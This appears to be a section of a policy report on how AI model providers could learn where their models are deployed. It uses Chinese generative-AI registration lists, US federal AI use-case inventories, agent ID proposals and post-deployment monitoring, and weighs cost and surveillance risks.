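The public lists contain much less than the regulator's files. The national list of filed services gave the model's name, the company, its location and a number when it first appeared in April 2024, according to DataGuidance's *China*. Local offices announce registered applications separately. Beijing had registered 352 by 19 November 2026, according to Jiemian's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and Shanghai had registered 211 by early August, according to Jiemian's *上海市新增11款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The two cities probably account for about half of the national total, though this reflects where companies register rather than where their users are.

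American providers can learn very little about their own customers from these lists. An application generally can't use the registration route if it calls an overseas model with no Chinese filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market. The lists are mainly useful to Chinese providers such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

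### Tesla's voice assistant

One entry from Shanghai is for Tesla's in-car voice assistant, which the city's regulator cleared on 20 April 2026. *特斯拉中国车机将接入豆包大模型* (天天值得买, 2026), a repost of a report from the financial outlet Star Market Daily, gives this date and names the model as ByteDance's Doubao. According to Tesla's terms of use, Doubao would handle commands for things like navigation and air conditioning in the Model Y L, while a DeepSeek model would handle conversation. Both would run through Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service.

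ByteDance surely already knew that Tesla was a customer, but the same steps would work for a company it had never heard of. It could search its account holders for the company's name, then check whether the account's tool schemas fit the product. For a car, an account whose software gives the model a tool for setting the temperature is probably the right one.

The date also helps identify test requests. Nearly all requests from before 20 April should have come from engineers, because Tesla couldn't lawfully have offered the service to the public yet. ByteDance would therefore have a large set of requests that it knew to be tests. Anthropic's researchers had no such set when they tried to explain the apparent data thefts in their sample. The date is less helpful for requests after April, because clearance doesn't mean that the service has launched. The report from late June still described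 the Doubao integration as a future plan.

If Volcano Engine runs its own copy of DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek receives none of Tesla's requests. DeepSeek could learn from Tesla's terms that its model was going into cars, but it would have no traffic to match to that information.

Neither company could tell from the entry how many cars use the assistant, who is speaking, or what happens after a wrong answer. In August, Xinhua's *Tesla integrates Chinese Doubao AI model for in-vehicle systems* (2026) described an assistant that sings, tells stories, coaches English and plays characters. Some of its users are probably child passengers, which the words "voice service" don't indicate.

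Xinhua also reports that Doubao handles casual conversation, which Tesla's earlier terms had assigned to DeepSeek. Tesla may have changed the arrangement, or the arrangement may differ between cars. Either way, someone relying on the earlier terms could now attribute half of the product to the wrong model.

It is unclear which list the assistant belongs on. The report uses the Chinese word for a full filing, but an assistant built on Doubao seems like it should be registered instead. The journalist may have used the word loosely. If not, some of the 1,245 filed services are applications of other companies' models, and the 955 registrations undercount such applications.

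### Federal inventories in the United States

The American lists cover how organisations use AI rather than what companies sell. An agency that buys an AI product is usually the deployer, so it is well placed to know how the product's answers are used.

The latest consolidated inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 use cases the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts only 41 participating agencies that year. The lower figure may leave out agencies that responded but had no individual uses to report.

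For each use, the inventory lists the agency, the subject area and the stage of development. Agencies also say whether a use is "high-impact", which means it must meet minimum risk management standards. These fields would answer some of the questions that are hardest to settle from API traffic. For example, FedScoop reports that most of the listed uses are still in pre-deployment or pilot phases, so a provider that finds convincing government prompts in its traffic shouldn't assume that a finished system sent them.

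However, the inventory has large gaps. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" for agencies to report every use of off-the-shelf commercial products individually. Agencies report these uses in consolidated form and certify each year that they exist. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for instance, has one file for individual uses and another for consolidated ones. If 500 employees at an agency summarise documents with a standard chatbot, the public may learn only that the agency uses AI in this way.

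The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't submit inventories under this guidance, so Claude's military uses wouldn't appear. Other agencies publish only the uses they consider releasable, according to OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*.

Many entries also have nothing to do with language models. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 282 generative uses among the 1,110 AI uses that selected agencies reported for 2024. A provider searching the full list for its own customers would first have to exclude hundreds of systems for tasks like predicting equipment failures or sorting images.

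### Missing entries and NASA's numbers

In a December 2023 audit, GAO compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the federal instructions. It told 15 agencies to add required information and make their data follow the guidance. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

NASA's totals show how much a count can depend on reporting. NASA listed 390 AI uses in the inventories that GAO audited and 425 for 2025. FedScoop describes the 2025 figure as an increase of roughly 2,260% on the previous year, which implies a total of only 18 for 2024. NASA surely didn't stop using nearly all of its AI and then start again. The extra 407 entries make up more than a fifth of the government-wide increase between 2024 and 2025. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that better reporting, new uses and NASA probably all contributed to that increase.

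A provider could make a serious mistake by treating such a list as complete. If it had found 300 NASA applications in its 2024 traffic, comparing them with the inventory would have suggested that at least 282 were false positives, even though the inventory was probably incomplete.

### A tool for reading tips

The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory includes a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to process tips from the public. The tool, which Palantir supplies, went into operation in May 2025. It summarises tips, translates those that aren't in English, and helps staff find urgent ones. The department says the tool uses commercially available large language models but doesn't name them.

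Suppose a Palantir account with a model provider began sending thousands of short messages in several languages that May, each with an instruction to summarise a tip. The entry would be strong evidence of what the application was and which agency was using it. The provider would also learn that the system was in operation, not just a trial.

But the entry doesn't name the model, so every provider that supplies Palantir might suspect that its own model is the one used. A provider that found no matching traffic couldn't rule its model out, because the model might run on a government cloud whose traffic the provider can't see. The entry also doesn't show what happens after a bad summary. If the model turns "he used to carry a gun" into "he carries a gun", the harm depends on whether an officer reads the original before knocking on the door.

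The missing model names also matter to agencies such as the Department of Health and Human Services, which told its employees in March to look for their dependencies on Claude. Brookings' figures imply that the department had about 450 inventory entries. If these had reliably named the underlying models, officials could have started by searching for "Claude".

### Accuracy on and off the list

A provider can use even an incomplete list to test a classifier, as long as nobody assumes that the listed applications are typical. For example, a Chinese provider could match 200 of its accounts to registered applications and open each product to see what it does. Suppose 40 are tutoring apps, and the provider's classifier, which reads only traffic, correctly flags 34 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the other 160 applications. It would then have found 85% of the tutoring apps, and 81% of its flags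 would be right.

The provider then runs the classifier on 10,000 unregistered accounts, mostly internal business tools, of which 2% are for tutoring. At the same error rates it finds 170 of the 200 tutoring products and wrongly flags 490 other accounts. Now only 26% of the flags are right. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The real result could be worse because the error rates might change too. A company's internal training software may closely resemble a tutoring app, and the registered accounts would contain few examples of it. To find out, the provider could pick 100 unregistered accounts at random and ask their owners what they had built.

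### Identifiers for AI agents

A register has one entry for a product that may run a million times a day. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, which anyone who deals with that instance could use to look up information about it. The paper compares this to aviation, where an ID can identify a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other planes of the same type.

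An agent ID would mainly give information to outsiders, unlike the user identifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic accept. Suppose Larkfield's assistant contacts a hospital's computer to book a specialist appointment. The hospital could use the ID to find out that Larkfield runs the assistant, whether anyone has certified it, and whom to call if it repeatedly books the same slot.

If Larkfield attached the same ID to its API requests, the model provider could also tell which requests belonged to one piece of work. This would largely solve the session-linking problem for that customer. If the hospital quoted the ID when reporting a mistake, the provider could find the requests that led to it.

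But an ID provides only the facts its issuer attaches to it, and someone running a fraudulent agent would prefer not to have one. Chan and colleagues therefore consider how other parties could encourage adoption. For example, a bank might refuse transfers from agents without an ID. They think IDs are most justified for systems that could have a large effect on the world, such as by making payments or contacting people.

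*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the standards behind "log in with" buttons so that an agent can prove who it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites cryptographically, so a site can confirm that the visitor is OpenAI's agent but can't tell from the signature why it is visiting.

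### Combining data from providers, integrators and authorities

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should help to connect the information that separate organisations usually hold about a model's integration, an application's use and the resulting harm. They give examples of the data governments could collect, drawing on how other industries share information.

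The connection matters because incident counts mean little without usage counts. If two CV-ranking tools built on the same model each have ten reported cases of discrimination, but one ranked 500,000 applicants and the other 5,000, the reported rate is 100 times higher for the second. The authority has the incident reports, the integrators know how many applicants they ranked, and the model provider knows which version of the model each tool called. None of them could both calculate the rates and check whether a model update had changed them without information from the others.

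Stein's later census of public tools is a small step in this direction, since a government body collected the data. But it needed no cooperation from companies, so it has no data on incidents and very little on use. The shared definitions that Anthropic asked NIST to promote would make companies' figures easier to compare, but each company would still choose what to publish.

### Cost, surveillance and stale entries

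Reporting takes more work than filling in a form, because somebody has to find all the applications first. OMB evidently decided that a complete list of individual uses wasn't worth the effort, even for agencies it can give orders to. A small integrator has no compliance department and might have to register the same product separately in several countries. But the amount of work depends heavily on the requirements. Displaying a model's name takes a minute, while preparing keyword lists, test questions and moderated test accounts could take weeks.

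The objection about surveillance is more serious. China's registration system helps the government control what people can read, as the blocked keywords show. A register could record an application's model and purpose without restricting content, but the government that built it could add restrictions later. Agent IDs carry a related risk. If a person's agent used the same ID at a pharmacy, a bank and a political meeting's sign-up page, whoever collected the records could piece together what she did that week.

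*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and discusses the risks to privacy and the concentration of power. One partial remedy would be to issue a new ID for every session and let only the issuer connect it to a person, perhaps under a court order. This would prevent a pharmacy and a bank from using the ID to match their records, though the issuer would still be able to link every session to a person.

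Entries also go out of date, since a federal inventory appears once a year and some integrators switch models every week. The makers of a register could require updates, but a company may not notice for months that its entry is outdated, because the error doesn't affect its product.

The provider's telemetry could help correct the register. If an application is listed as using ByteDance's Doubao but its account hasn't sent a request since June, the entry is probably wrong, or the traffic now arrives through a reseller. ByteDance could ask the company which explanation is correct.
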